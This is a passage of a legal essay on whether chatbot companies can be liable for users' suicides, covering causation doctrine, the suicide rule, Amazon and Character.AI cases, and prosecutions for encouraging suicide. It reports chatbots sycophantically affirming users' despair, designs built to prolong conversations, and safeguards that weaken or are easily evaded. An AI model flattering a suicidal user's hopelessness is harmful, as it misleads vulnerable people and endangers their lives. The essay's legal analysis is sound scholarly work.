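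This follows if manipulation is defined by a hidden purpose. The Court of Appeal reasoned this way in *Field*, where the victim's choice was uninformed because he did not know the defendant's purpose. A language model may have no purpose to hide. But on the article's own explanation, what mattered was the campaign's effect on the victim's mind. The same damage would have made him less free if it had come from a machine that nobody had told to harm him.

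Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. A model can therefore become sycophantic although nobody at the company wanted it to flatter users or make them despair. Suppose the man of 35 asks whether his life can improve, and the chatbot writes that it probably can't. He takes this as independent evidence, but the reply depends on his own mood, and the model would have written something hopeful if he had sounded hopeful. He is therefore misinformed about something that matters to his decision, even though nobody has lied to him.

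This argument needs care, because a gloomy novel or a long winter can also make someone less able to resist despair, and we don't call that manipulation. Some users also know that chatbots tend to agree with them, and give the replies less weight. The argument is strongest for a user who trusted the chatbot's judgement and didn't know how its replies depended on his own messages. A boy of 14 seems more likely than an adult to be in that position.

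The company had purposes, even if the model had none. The families allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep conversations going. A casino that builds a machine to keep people playing does not want them to lose their homes, but it may know that some of them will be ruined. If a design keeps a suicidal person in a harmful conversation because it keeps everyone in conversation, the company has aimed at the means by which he was harmed. That falls well short of the intention in *Field*, but it still makes the chatbot quite unlike a long winter. If nobody could have foreseen what the design would do, there may be no one to blame for a real loss of freedom. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

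### Respect for the person who died

One could object that this line of argument disrespects the dead by describing a man's last and most serious decision as something a piece of software did to him. Simester quotes a related concern from Hart and Honoré, who thought that respect for people as distinct persons would be "much weakened" if we couldn't see ourselves as separate authors of the changes we make in the world.

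The argument may also apply too broadly. If encouragement makes a choice unfree, then someone who leaves his wife or changes his religion after months of talking to a chatbot did not choose freely, and neither did someone who decided to live because a chatbot talked him out of suicide. By the same reasoning, if a man dies by suicide after a woman leaves him, she seems to be a cause of his death, perhaps a stronger one than any chatbot.

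Responsibility can be shared. Feinberg claimed that an act can belong to both people, and Gardner argues that one person's causal contribution does not automatically reduce another's. If A hires B to kill someone, B contributes exactly as much to the death as if he had acted alone. Similarly, we can say that the chatbot's replies helped cause the man's death without denying that the decision was his. Calling the decision his does not imply that he deserves blame, since we can recognise that a desperate person made a choice and feel only sorrow about it.

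Sharing responsibility does not answer the objection about the rejected lover. The woman who left him may well be a factual cause of his death, and a court could not distinguish her from the company by measuring causal influence. But she was entitled to leave and did nothing careless or wrong, while a company that builds a product that encourages suicidal people to die has arguably done something wrong. So the objection shows that causation and freedom alone can't settle who is liable. Anyone who wants to hold the company responsible also needs to say what it should have done differently.

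The objection also counts against companies that use it selectively. If a company calls a boy's death his own free decision, but its terms of use class him as too young to use the product without a parent's consent, it respects his agency only when convenient. According to OpenAI's court filing, Adam Raine had used ChatGPT without that consent. This may help the company show that he broke its rules, but it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that he was mature enough for his choice to relieve everyone else of responsibility.

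### How ordinary people judge

Hart and Honoré claimed to describe how ordinary people think about causes, and ordinary people would sit on the juries in these cases. Summers reviews experiments that have tested some of their claims. In one, by McClure and colleagues, participants rated a person who revived the forest fire as causally more important than a wind that did so, as Hart and Honoré would have predicted. In later experiments with stories about a drug overdose, an icy road and an avalanche, people also preferred to name a voluntary act as the cause, even when a natural event was just as likely to produce the result.

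These findings support the view that people give special weight to voluntary acts. They are weaker evidence that a voluntary act stops people from seeing an earlier person as a cause, because a juror could rate the second person as a major cause and still think the first contributed. The forest fire is also a poor model of a chatbot case, because the person who dropped the cigarette had never spoken to the person with the petrol, whereas the chatbot had been talking to the user for months.

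Researchers have also tested whether a later actor must be informed for their choice to break the chain of causation, and Summers reports that the evidence tends to support this requirement. But as of 2018, Summers wrote, nobody had tested what happens when pressure, panic or a sense of duty limits the actor's freedom. Studies of whether the actor must intend the result had contradictory findings. The evidence is therefore weakest on freedom and intent, which would matter most in a trial over a suicide.

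People's views about right and wrong also affect their judgements of cause. Knobe and Fraser told 18 participants a story about a university department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants rated how far each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 (not at all) to +3 (fully). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although each had taken a pen.

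The sample was tiny, but Summers cites several other studies with similar results. If jurors think the same way, they will see a company as more of a cause once they believe it broke a safety rule. They may also see the user as more of a cause if they accept OpenAI's claim that he misused the product. Some psychologists think this happens because a broken rule makes it easier to imagine things going differently, while others think people first decide whom to blame and then adjust their view of what caused the harm. If the second explanation is right, evidence about how OpenAI weighed safety against speed could change a jury's answer to a question that is supposed to be only about causation.

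Summers also mentions a finding that people tend to see intentional acts as robust, meaning that the result would probably have followed even if other circumstances had been different. That makes sense for a determined arsonist, who will find another match if the first one goes out, but it is often wrong about suicidal people, many of whom are ambivalent. A juror who assumes the 35-year-old man was as determined as the arsonist will tend to overlook how much the chatbot's replies could have mattered.

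## Suicide and foreseeability in negligence law

American judges have seldom had to decide how free a suicidal person's choice was. Under the suicide rule, they treated almost every suicide as a superseding cause, no matter how predictable it was or who had contributed to it. Some courts now reject or limit the rule. In 2026, two courts did so in suits against Amazon, with allegations that partly resemble those in the chatbot cases.

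### Two grounds for one rule

In *The Causes of Minor Suicide*, Toomey (2024) connects the rule to a time when English and colonial American law treated suicide as a felony committed by the dead person alone. That view faded in the United States during the nineteenth century, but moral disapproval persisted, and judges continued to treat a suicide as one person's act. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), the court held that a suicide was not a foreseeable result of the person's earlier injuries. It also held that the suicide was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation, so nobody else was liable for the death.

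Judges have often treated unforeseeability and the broken chain of causation as one ground, but a family has to answer them differently. Unforeseeability concerns what the defendant could have expected, and evidence can rebut it. If a hospital's notes record a patient's threats of suicide, the hospital can hardly claim that his death was unforeseeable. The broken chain is a cruder version of Hart and Honoré's free-choice principle, and evidence of what the defendant knew cannot rebut it. Under this ground, a company could have read every message in which a user wrote that he wanted to die and still escape liability, because the final decision was his.

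In 1994 an Ohio court relied on both grounds to dismiss a suit over a teenager who died by suicide after abuse by an adult. Mark Geistfeld, writing in Jotwell in 2019, reported that courts in nearly every American jurisdiction still dismissed most negligence claims over suicide, though a family might recover for the injury that had led to it. *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis*, an October 2025 post on a torts law blog, still described the rule as the prevailing approach but added that more courts were moving toward abandoning it.

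### Exceptions to the rule

Courts have long made an exception where the defendant's negligence drove the person insane. In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, Justice Whitener (2026) recounts a 1930 Washington case about Harvey Arsnow. A taxi severely injured Arsnow, his suit against the taxi company ended in a mistrial, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards. The court held that his widow could recover only if he had acted in delirium or frenzy, or on an uncontrollable impulse produced by his injuries, and she could not prove that he had.

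This exception might help the family of a user whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced, which is roughly the allegation in the federal suit over Suzanne Adams and her son. It is a poor fit for a teenager who grows steadily more hopeless over seven months and plans his death. His family would have to prove that he had lost control of himself, and the company would cite his coherent messages in the chat log as evidence that he had not. Toomey objects that "insanity" has not been a medical diagnosis for about a century. Some courts have interpreted the idea broadly, though. In 1994 a Wyoming court let a family pursue a claim that years of sexual abuse had made a suicide involuntary.

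Hospitals, jails, schools and psychiatrists may have a duty to prevent suicide. If a hospital must keep a patient from suicide, excusing it because he attempted suicide makes little sense. A Washington appeals court rejected that defence in *Hunt v. King County* (1971), where the hospital already knew that the patient was at risk. Nevada's Supreme Court reached a similar result in June 2025, when Justice Lee wrote that the state had never excused medical providers in this way and declined to begin doing so. Under that decision, as summarised in *Bourne vs. Valdes, M.D* (Bergquist, 2025), ordinary malpractice law now determines whether a doctor is liable for a patient's suicide.

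Negligence law treats ordinary confidants differently from hospitals. In *Webstad v. Stortini* (1996), a woman harmed herself during a dispute with her partner, assured him that she would be fine and talked him out of getting medical help. He called for help at once when she lost consciousness, but she died the next morning. Her son sued him, and a Washington appeals court ruled that he had no duty to prevent her suicide. A chatbot that someone treats as a friend falls between a confidant and a hospital, because it belongs to a business that may profit from the confidences but can't confine the user as a hospital can.

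Courts are also more willing to award damages when the defendant meant to do harm. According to Geistfeld, most courts allow recovery for an intentional tort, usually the intentional infliction of emotional distress, if it was a substantial factor in the suicide. Megan Garcia brought this claim against Character Technologies and the other defendants, and Judge Conway dismissed it. The dismissal is unsurprising, since nobody seriously suggests that these companies want to distress their customers. The families therefore depend mostly on negligence and product liability.

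### The risk that made the conduct careless

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts may adopt or ignore. The third Restatement of torts limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning legally wrongful. The same limit applies when an independent act was also a factual cause of the harm. Under this approach, a suicide doesn't automatically free the defendant from liability. A court has to identify the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless and then decide whether the death resulted from one of them.

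Suppose a chatbot company leaves its customers' card numbers unprotected, thieves empty a man's bank account, and he dies by suicide. Leaving the numbers unprotected was careless because of the risk of theft, so the company is probably not liable for his death. Now suppose the company releases a chatbot even though its own tests show that the chatbot encourages suicidal users. Releasing it is careless because someone may die by suicide. If the suicide freed the company from liability, the duty to guard against it would be pointless.

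The test is less clear when the wrong is less directly connected to the death. Garcia complained about the characters' sexual conversations with her 14-year-old son as well as remarks about suicide. Two careful judges could reach opposite results about the sexual conversations, depending on how they describe the risk. A judge who describes it as "serious emotional harm" may see a suicide as an example of that harm, while one who describes it as "sexual exploitation" is more likely to see a suicide as a separate consequence.

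The test also does not guarantee that a family will reach a jury, because the harm must still be foreseeable. Toomey begins with Adam Tonn, a 14-year-old in Arizona who died by suicide in 2010. His father sued the boy's mother and stepfather, alleging that they had carelessly stored something dangerous at home. The Arizona courts ruled that the death was unforeseeable because Tonn had shown no notable signs of depression or suicidal thinking. A psychologist who had seen him twice had noticed none. The judges therefore treated the suicide as a superseding cause, and no jury considered whether the storage had been careless.

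That reasoning seems wrong even on the Restatement's own terms. Parents should lock dangerous things away partly because they can't tell which teenager is at risk. The courts asked whether this boy's suicide was foreseeable, but they could have asked whether a suicide was foreseeable in a house with a teenager.

### Whether to abolish the rule

Alex Long, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, made the best-known case against the rule in *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* (2019). He found a slight trend towards ordinary tort principles and urged courts to follow it. He traced the special treatment of suicide to religious disapproval, stigma about mental illness, and judges' worries about how far liability for emotional injury might spread. A modern court could comfortably give only the last of these as a reason.

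Long would instead allow recovery where the negligent conduct was especially likely to lead to suicide. He expected few families to succeed, since even experts cannot reliably identify people at high risk. Geistfeld accepts the proposal but thinks many more families should succeed under it. A company that carelessly exposes people to a carcinogen can be liable to those who develop cancer, even though nobody could have predicted which of them would. Geistfeld thinks a suicide can be foreseeable in the same way, because severe and lasting pain or distress makes suicide substantially more likely.

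Geistfeld would also require less proof of causation. Once a plaintiff has shown that negligence caused a bodily injury, courts demand less certainty about the extent of the resulting harm, and he would count a later suicide as part of that harm. This would have helped Arsnow's widow more than it helps the chatbot families. In their cases, the user usually had no earlier bodily injury, and the main dispute is whether the chatbot harmed the user at all.

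In a concurring opinion in *Scott*, Justice Mungia of the Washington Supreme Court cited Long and called for an end to the rule. He argued in part that Washington courts adopted it when a plaintiff who was even slightly at fault for an injury recovered nothing. Since 1973, Washington has instead reduced damages to account for the victim's fault, and Mungia considers it odd to keep a complete bar for suicide alone. This seems right but not conclusive, since a court could accept shared fault in general and still hold that some acts are too independent for the defendant to share the fault.

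He also argues that a decision to die is not legally voluntary, because the person makes it under the duress of unbearable pain. He compares it to signing a confession to stop painful electric shocks. But the person who gives the shocks also wants the confession, whereas a suicidal person's pain may have nothing to do with the defendant. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his first one, because if people who die by suicide act under duress, it is unclear what fault of theirs a jury should weigh against the company's.

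There are serious reasons to keep some limit on liability. Amazon told the Washington court that there was no principled way to say how many misuses of a product should oblige a seller to withdraw it. A shop might face a jury after hearing of one case. A flat rule against liability also lets a judge dismiss a weak suit early. A foreseeability test can mean years of litigation, after which jurors who already know about the death decide whether someone should have foreseen it. Liability may also deter the people best placed to help. A therapist might turn away suicidal patients, and a chatbot company might make its product end every conversation about suicide, including those that keep someone alive.

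Most of these worries concern who owes a duty and how much care is reasonable. Courts can deal with them directly, as the *Webstad* court did when it found that a frightened partner had no duty. The suicide rule protects that partner, but it also protects a company that knew its product was dangerous and did nothing.

Toomey wants to go further than Long for children. In 2019, 1,646 people under 18 died by suicide in the United States, 15.6% of all deaths at that age. He notes that the parts of the brain that control emotional impulses keep developing well into a person's twenties. He proposes that courts treat a child's suicide as foreseeable, without asking a jury, if a parent or guardian abused the child, ignored requests for help or warning signs, or carelessly provided the means.

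Toomey hopes to deter such conduct, but damages are unlikely to deter a parent who isn't deterred by the danger of losing a child. The deterrence argument is stronger for companies, which set budgets for safety work and can compare them with the cost of lawsuits. However, his proposal doesn't cover companies, because he bases it on parents' control over a child's daily life and medical care. If courts adopted it as written, foreseeability would be easier to show against a grieving parent than against the company whose chatbot the child was using.

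### *Scott v. Amazon*

Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 using a product they had bought on Amazon. Their families allege that the product has no legitimate household use at the purity sold, that bereaved parents had warned Amazon as early as 2018, and that two other online marketplaces had stopped selling it by 2020. They also allege that Amazon deleted reviews in which relatives described the deaths, and that its site recommended other items that would aid a suicide, including a book of instructions.

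The trial judge let the families proceed, but an appeals court ordered dismissal in 2024. It held in *Ruth Scott v. Amazon.com* that Washington sellers have no duty to protect buyers against intentional misuse and that the suicides broke the chain of causation. On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Whitener held that the suicides were not a superseding cause as a matter of law and that a jury should decide whether they were foreseeable.

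Whitener wrote in the Amazon case that the suicide rule from Arsnow's case "does not control here", whereas Mungia would have overturned it. She relied instead on *Hunt*, comparing Amazon to the hospital that knew its patient was at risk. Her opinion is narrower than the torts blog reported in *Washington Court allows claim against Amazon based on plaintiffs' decedent's suicide* (2026), which said the court had rejected the rule.

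The hospital knew about one patient, whereas the families mainly allege that Amazon knew about a risk among its customers in general. The comparison overlooks this important difference. Whitener nevertheless described the families' theory as being that Amazon knew these four people were at risk. In effect, she treated knowledge of a general pattern as knowledge about particular people, at least at this stage of the case. This is easier to accept for a product that allegedly has no household use, because almost any private buyer would then be a reason for concern.

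Whitener answered Amazon's objection about the frequency of misuse by saying that Amazon was overstating what it means to deny a motion to dismiss, and that it could still raise misuse as a defence. The question of how many warnings were enough is therefore left for trial. Justice González, who also wrote separately, focused on the recommendations. He saw no difference between an algorithm that markets such products together and a shopkeeper who puts them on the same shelf, and he thought a jury could find the conduct reckless or even intentional. That reasoning should worry chatbot companies, because it attributes to a company what its software does automatically.

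Three weeks later, in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied *Scott* and revived the families' suit over the deaths of Ethan McCarthy and Kristine Jónsson. The judges held that, on the alleged facts, the chain of causation was not broken by the fact that both had bought the product in order to die. They emphasised the allegation that Amazon had known since at least 2018 that teenagers were buying it for this purpose. The ruling is unpublished and sets no general precedent.

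Both decisions apply Washington law, and neither binds the California judge who is hearing the ChatGPT cases. Nobody has yet found Amazon negligent. But if other courts follow *Scott*, a chatbot company will find it much harder to end a case early by arguing that the user's suicide broke the chain of causation.

### The duty of care in *Garcia*

Even without the suicide rule, a family must show that the company owed the user a duty of care. Judge Conway considered this requirement in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), where the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell Setzer.

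Under Florida law, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide, but they can assume that duty by taking custody and control of the person. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell but argued that control over the app was enough. Conway noted that they cited no authority for this. A Florida hospital's duty rests on the patient's confinement and on its power to supervise, monitor and restrain him, whereas Character Technologies could perhaps monitor Sewell but could not restrain him.

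Conway found a duty on a different ground. The Florida Supreme Court has held that a legal duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Florida courts call this a zone of risk, and they also require that the defendant be in a position to control the risk. Conway pointed to numerous allegations that the defendants knew the dangers. For example, Google allegedly refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and Google employees worried that users would read too much meaning into such a program's text. Conway concluded that the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control by releasing Character.AI to the public, and therefore had a duty to reduce that risk or take sufficient precautions.

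This reasoning suits chatbots better than the analogy with a hospital because it treats the company as the source of a danger instead of a bystander who failed to rescue someone, and it doesn't require the company to have known about Sewell himself. But the alleged warnings are weak evidence that suicide was foreseeable, because someone who reads too much into a chatbot's words might instead lose money, fall in love or believe a false diagnosis. The allegation can support a general duty at the pleading stage, but at trial the company could have argued that a suicide went well beyond what the warnings described.

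### Users in general or this user

The Arizona courts wanted signs that Tonn in particular was suicidal, while Whitener accepted what Amazon allegedly knew about its customers. A chatbot company may have both kinds of knowledge, since it can estimate how many of its users are suicidal and use software to examine what each user writes.

OpenAI would have trouble denying general foreseeability. It published its estimate of how many users write about suicide in October 2025, six months after Adam Raine died, so the estimate alone can't prove what the company knew while he was alive. But any company with hundreds of millions of users can work out from public statistics that some of them will be suicidal. The Raines also allege that OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's instructions for conversations about self-harm in May 2024, which, if true, would show that the company could foresee such conversations.

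That shows only that suicidal people would foreseeably use ChatGPT. To satisfy the Restatement's test, a family also has to show that the company should have expected its own careless conduct to endanger such users, for instance because tests had shown that the safeguards weakened in long conversations. Knowing that suicidal people use the product also counts less against the company here than it did in *Scott*. If Amazon's product had no household use, Amazon could have stopped selling it to private buyers with little harm to anyone. ChatGPT has countless harmless uses, and some suicidal users may be safer with it than without it. The company's knowledge is therefore a much stronger reason to make the chatbot's replies safer than to withdraw it.

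Even knowledge about one user rarely lets a company predict a suicide. Suppose that all of the roughly 1,300 ChatGPT users expected to die by suicide in a given week were among the 1.2 million in OpenAI's weekly estimate. A person in that group would then have about a 1 in 920 chance of dying by suicide that week. That is more than 600 times the average user's risk, but a prediction that the person would die would still almost always be wrong.

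Negligence law has never required a harm to be probable in order to be foreseeable. If it did, almost no individual suicide would be foreseeable, even to a psychiatrist. A driver who looks at his phone for a few seconds is very unlikely to kill anyone, but a fatal crash would still be foreseeable. Probability matters more when a court asks what precautions were reasonable. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot just stops discussing methods with someone who might be suicidal. It may be frightening or even dangerous if the company sends the police to the person's home, so the company should have much stronger evidence before doing that. A single warning could therefore be enough to require a safer reply but far too little to require a call to the police.

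The Raines allege that OpenAI had many warnings. In the amended complaint, their law firm, Edelson PC, says that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline", and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

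OpenAI could answer that just over half of the flags, 196 of 377, scored no higher than 50%. A high score also means only that a message is probably about self-harm, not that its writer is about to die. Adam was writing far more by April, so the weekly rise in flags doesn't prove that a larger share of his messages was alarming. But someone responsible for the safety of a 16-year-old would have wanted to know about more than 20 flags a week, whatever else he was writing about.

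It is harder to say whether a company knows what its software has recorded if no employee ever looked. The Raines don't have to prove that anyone read the flags, though, because the test is what the company should have expected. In his concurrence in *Scott*, Mungia makes a related argument from negligent entrustment, the rule that makes a supplier liable for handing something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise". In the Washington case he cites, a gun shop owner gave a gun to a visibly drunk customer, who left and shot someone. Mungia thinks the rule should also cover online sellers who never see their customers, if they have reason to know that a customer is vulnerable. Stored records of a user's age and distress would be strong evidence that a company had reason to know. But the rule applies to physical goods, and OpenAI argues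 that ChatGPT is a service.

If flagging messages that suggest a risk of suicide makes a company liable, it may be tempted to stop scanning for them. General foreseeability helps to prevent this, because a company that knows many of its users are suicidal may be careless if it chooses not to look for them, much as a swimming pool's owner can't escape responsibility for drownings by sending the lifeguards home. Courts would still have to consider privacy, since many people wouldn't want a company to read everything they write.

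OpenAI's answer in *Raine*, as LexisNexis quotes it, lists "unforeseeable use" among the kinds of misuse it attributes to Adam. The company may mean that it couldn't have foreseen how he would get around its safeguards, but teenagers often get around rules, and researchers have found chatbots' safeguards easy to evade. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also relies on what Adam told the chatbot about his earlier suicidal thoughts and on more than 100 replies directing him to seek help. OpenAI will struggle to persuade a jury that it couldn't have foreseen the danger when its own defence shows that Adam disclosed it to the chatbot and that the chatbot responded to it so often.

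## Prosecutions of people who encouraged a suicide

Prosecutors have occasionally gone beyond negligence law and secured jail sentences for people because of what they said or typed to someone who then died by suicide. These defendants are the closest human counterparts to the chatbots in the families' complaints. One defendant lived in a different country from the people who died and never met them.

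### Michelle Carter and Conrad Roy

Conrad Roy, 18, died by suicide in Massachusetts on July 12, 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17 and lived in another town. They rarely saw each other and communicated mostly by text and phone. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019) recounts that Roy had attempted suicide several times since October 2012, and that each time he gave up the attempt or sought rescue.

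Carter at first urged him to get help. In June 2014, when she was planning to go to a psychiatric hospital for an eating disorder, she asked him to come too, but he refused. In later messages, she helped him plan his death, played down his worries about his family, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to go through with it.

On the evening Roy died, he and Carter had two phone calls of more than 40 minutes each. Nobody recorded the calls, so the main evidence of what Carter said is a text she sent to a friend two months later. She wrote that Roy had become frightened and broken off the attempt, and that she had told him to go back.

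Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter. The crime is causing a death by "wanton or reckless" conduct, meaning intentional conduct that is highly likely to do someone substantial harm. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to die.

Carter's lawyers asked the courts to dismiss the charge, arguing that words spoken from miles away could not have caused Roy's death because he made the final decision. In July 2016 the Supreme Judicial Court allowed the prosecution to continue. Justice Cordy wrote that Carter was at least virtually present and had put constant pressure on Roy, who was already fragile. The court therefore found probable cause to believe that she had overcome his will. If she had, his return to the attempt was not an independent intervening act.

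Carter waived a jury trial, so Judge Lawrence Moniz decided the case. In June 2017 he found that her conduct between June 30 and July 12, which included most of the texts, was wanton and reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved that it caused the death. Roy had done extensive research, made the preparations and begun the attempt himself. But when he stopped, he broke what Moniz called the "chain of self-causation". Carter then told him to resume, although she knew about his fears and doubts, and he obeyed. Moniz found beyond reasonable doubt that her instruction caused his death.

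He also relied on her failure to call for help. Under an earlier Massachusetts decision, a person who creates a life-threatening risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it. Carter knew where Roy was and had his mother's and sister's phone numbers, but she called no one and didn't tell him to stop.

Moniz thought it irrelevant that Roy might have died in a later attempt. He cited *Commonwealth v. Bowen*, an 1816 case in which prosecutors charged a prisoner named Bowen with murder for urging the man in the next cell to kill himself. The man died about six hours before his scheduled execution. The jury acquitted Bowen, but the case supports the argument that hastening a death, even by a few hours, counts as causing it. The Raines could make the same argument.

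In August 2017 Moniz sentenced Carter to two and a half years, with 15 months to serve and the rest suspended. She went to jail after the Supreme Judicial Court upheld her conviction in February 2019, and was released early for good behaviour in January 2020. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

### Criticisms of the *Carter* rulings

The only direct account of the instruction for which Carter was convicted is her own text, and she was not a reliable narrator. Two days before Roy died, she told friends he was missing although she was in contact with him. Prosecutors argued that she wanted their attention. If so, she might also have exaggerated her part in his death. Justice Kafker, who wrote the 2019 opinion, answered that the law requires only some independent evidence that the crime was real. He pointed to the phone calls and Carter's earlier messages. These make her account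 plausible, but they can't show what she said after Roy stopped. In a chatbot case, the company's servers would normally hold the exact words.

Her lawyers also pointed out that Moniz never expressly found that she had coerced Roy. Kafker held that the finding of causation included coercion, "in the sense of overpowering the victim's will", but he didn't explain how to distinguish overpowering someone's will from persuading them. Roy was miles from her and could have hung up. Under the rule in *Kennedy* that a free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation, the result would depend on whether Roy, who was 18, ill and frightened, was too vulnerable to choose freely.

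Carter also argued that she had no fair warning that words alone could be manslaughter. Kafker cited three older cases of self-inflicted death, but one of them, *Bowen*, ended in an acquittal, and the defendants in the other two did more than talk. In one, a husband taunted his suicidal wife, handed her the means and explained how to use it. In the other, two men played a deadly game of chance with the person who died. The court itself had said in 2016 that it had never considered such a charge based on words alone. Carter's complaint was reasonable, though anyone in her position should have known that what she was doing was dangerous and wrong.

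Kafker held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect words that are an essential part of a crime. He limited the ruling to reckless pressure that overpowers someone's will to live. It does not cover general discussion of suicide or conversations with terminally ill adults about ending their lives.

Moniz did not find that the earlier texts caused Roy's death, but they help explain why a few words on the phone influenced Roy so strongly. If the instruction worked only because of the weeks of pressure, the pressure was a factual cause too. Perhaps Moniz had a reasonable doubt that the texts were a cause, because Roy had done so much of the planning himself. A prosecutor with months of harmful chatbot messages but no clear turning point would probably face the same doubt.

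### William Melchert-Dinkel

William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, looked for suicidal people on the internet. He posed as a suicidal young female nurse and told them he would also end his life. Two of the people he wrote to died by suicide: Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old in England, in 2005, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Canada, in 2008. He told police he did it for the "thrill of the chase", according to WBUR (2014).

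Minnesota made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. In 2011 a judge convicted William Francis Melchert-Dinkel of advising and encouraging two people's suicides. In March 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* and struck the words "advises" and "encourages" from the statute because they violated the First Amendment. It upheld the ban on assisting.

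The state had argued, as Massachusetts later did, that the speech was part of a crime. The Minnesota court replied that suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada, so encouraging it could not be part of one. The state also could not rely on the statute that made encouragement a crime, because that would be circular. The law therefore had to be narrowly drawn to protect life. The court defined assisting as giving a particular person what he needs to die by suicide, which can include instructions and is closely connected to the death. But the ban on encouraging suicide covered mere expressions of support for it, and could have reached ordinary discussions of the subject.

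Carter's prosecutors avoided this problem by charging her with manslaughter, which required proof that her words caused the death. This is difficult to prove, but the requirement keeps the crime from covering everyone who expresses a repugnant opinion about suicide.

People have criticised the Minnesota ruling for opposite reasons. The blog post *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (Dorf on Law, 2014) concluded that the majority was wrong and questioned its decision to strike down part of the ban. The dissenting justice agreed with striking down that part but thought that assisting required something more concrete than speech. He warned that the law might otherwise cover publishing a book that described methods. The majority answered that the statute applied only to speech aimed at a particular person. A chatbot's reply to one user would probably meet that requirement, unlike a book with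 the same information.

The case then went back to the trial judge, who convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. In December 2015, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld only the first conviction (*State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel*). Melchert-Dinkel had given Drybrough detailed practical instructions, which Drybrough appeared to have followed. But he had given Kajouji mostly encouragement, general advice and a false promise to die too, and she had chosen a different method from the one he recommended. KROC News' *State Appeals Court To Reconsider Assisted Suicide Case* reported that he had served almost six months in jail.

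There seems to be little moral difference between his treatment of the two. The legal result depended on the practical detail in his messages, and his cruelest deception had little effect on it. The Supreme Court had already ruled that lying did not by itself remove constitutional protection, and had found no fraud because he gained nothing of material value.

Melchert-Dinkel denied causing Drybrough's death. He argued that Drybrough had already decided on a method, had received instructions from someone else as well, and had died four days after their last contact. The appeals court found that Drybrough was still considering alternatives. It held that the help need not be the only cause or come immediately before the death. This standard is easier for a prosecutor to meet than Moniz's approach in *Carter* because it requires no command at a decisive moment, although Melchert-Dinkel still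 had to intend to help.

### Inyoung You

The decisive evidence in Carter's case was one instruction, but prosecutors in Boston relied more on sustained pressure when they charged Inyoung You with involuntary manslaughter in 2019. Her boyfriend of about 18 months, Alexander Urtula, a 22-year-old Boston College student, had died by suicide that May, on the day of his graduation ceremony. Prosecutors said that she had sent him more than 47,000 texts in the last two months of his life, many urging him to die, and that she knew he was depressed.

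Inyoung You was nearby when Alexander Urtula died. Her lawyers said she had tried to stop him and had contacted his brother. If so, her conduct differed sharply from Carter's, although a last attempt to help would not undo months of abuse.

Inyoung You pleaded guilty in December 2021 and received a suspended sentence of two and a half years with ten years of probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether her pressure on Urtula had caused his death. Her case shows that prosecutors are willing to bring such a charge, but it is a much weaker precedent on causation than *Carter*.

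### Making encouragement an offence

Legislators can avoid most of the causation problem by making the encouragement itself a crime. In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 abolished the crime of suicide but made it an offence to help someone else die by suicide. Parliament rewrote that offence in 2009. A person now commits it by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide or attempted suicide, intending to encourage or assist it. Nobody has to die or attempt suicide, and the defendant need not know who the other person is. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

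If Carter had sent her messages in England, a prosecutor could have relied on the texts alone, without proving what she said on the phone or that Roy would have lived without her. But the prosecutor would have had to prove that she intended to encourage Roy's suicide, whereas recklessness was enough in Massachusetts.

California Penal Code § 401 makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide, so carelessness is not enough. The text doesn't expressly require a death, but California courts have required active and intentional participation in a particular suicidal act. The bans on advice and encouragement could face the objection that succeeded in Minnesota.

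The four families who rely on § 401 in their negligence claims against OpenAI have to reconcile a claim of carelessness with a statute about deliberate conduct. A chatbot's reply can encourage suicide without anyone intending it to, but to show a violation, the families will have to identify someone who acted deliberately.

An offence like England's is therefore of limited help in a chatbot case. The prosecutor does not have to show that the chatbot caused the death, though a complete log might make that possible, but must prove an intention that may not have existed.

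### Germany and the *Sirius* case

German law generally does not punish a person for assisting or inciting a suicide if the suicide was a free and responsible choice. Suicide is not a crime in Germany, so a person who assists or incites it is not an accomplice to a crime. Killing someone at their request is a separate offence, because the person who was asked carries out the killing.

In the *Sirius* case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1983, a man had gained the complete trust of a younger woman over several years. He told her that he came from the star Sirius and that she could live on in a new body that was waiting for her. He also persuaded her to insure her life in his favour. She then followed the instructions he gave her by phone, but survived.

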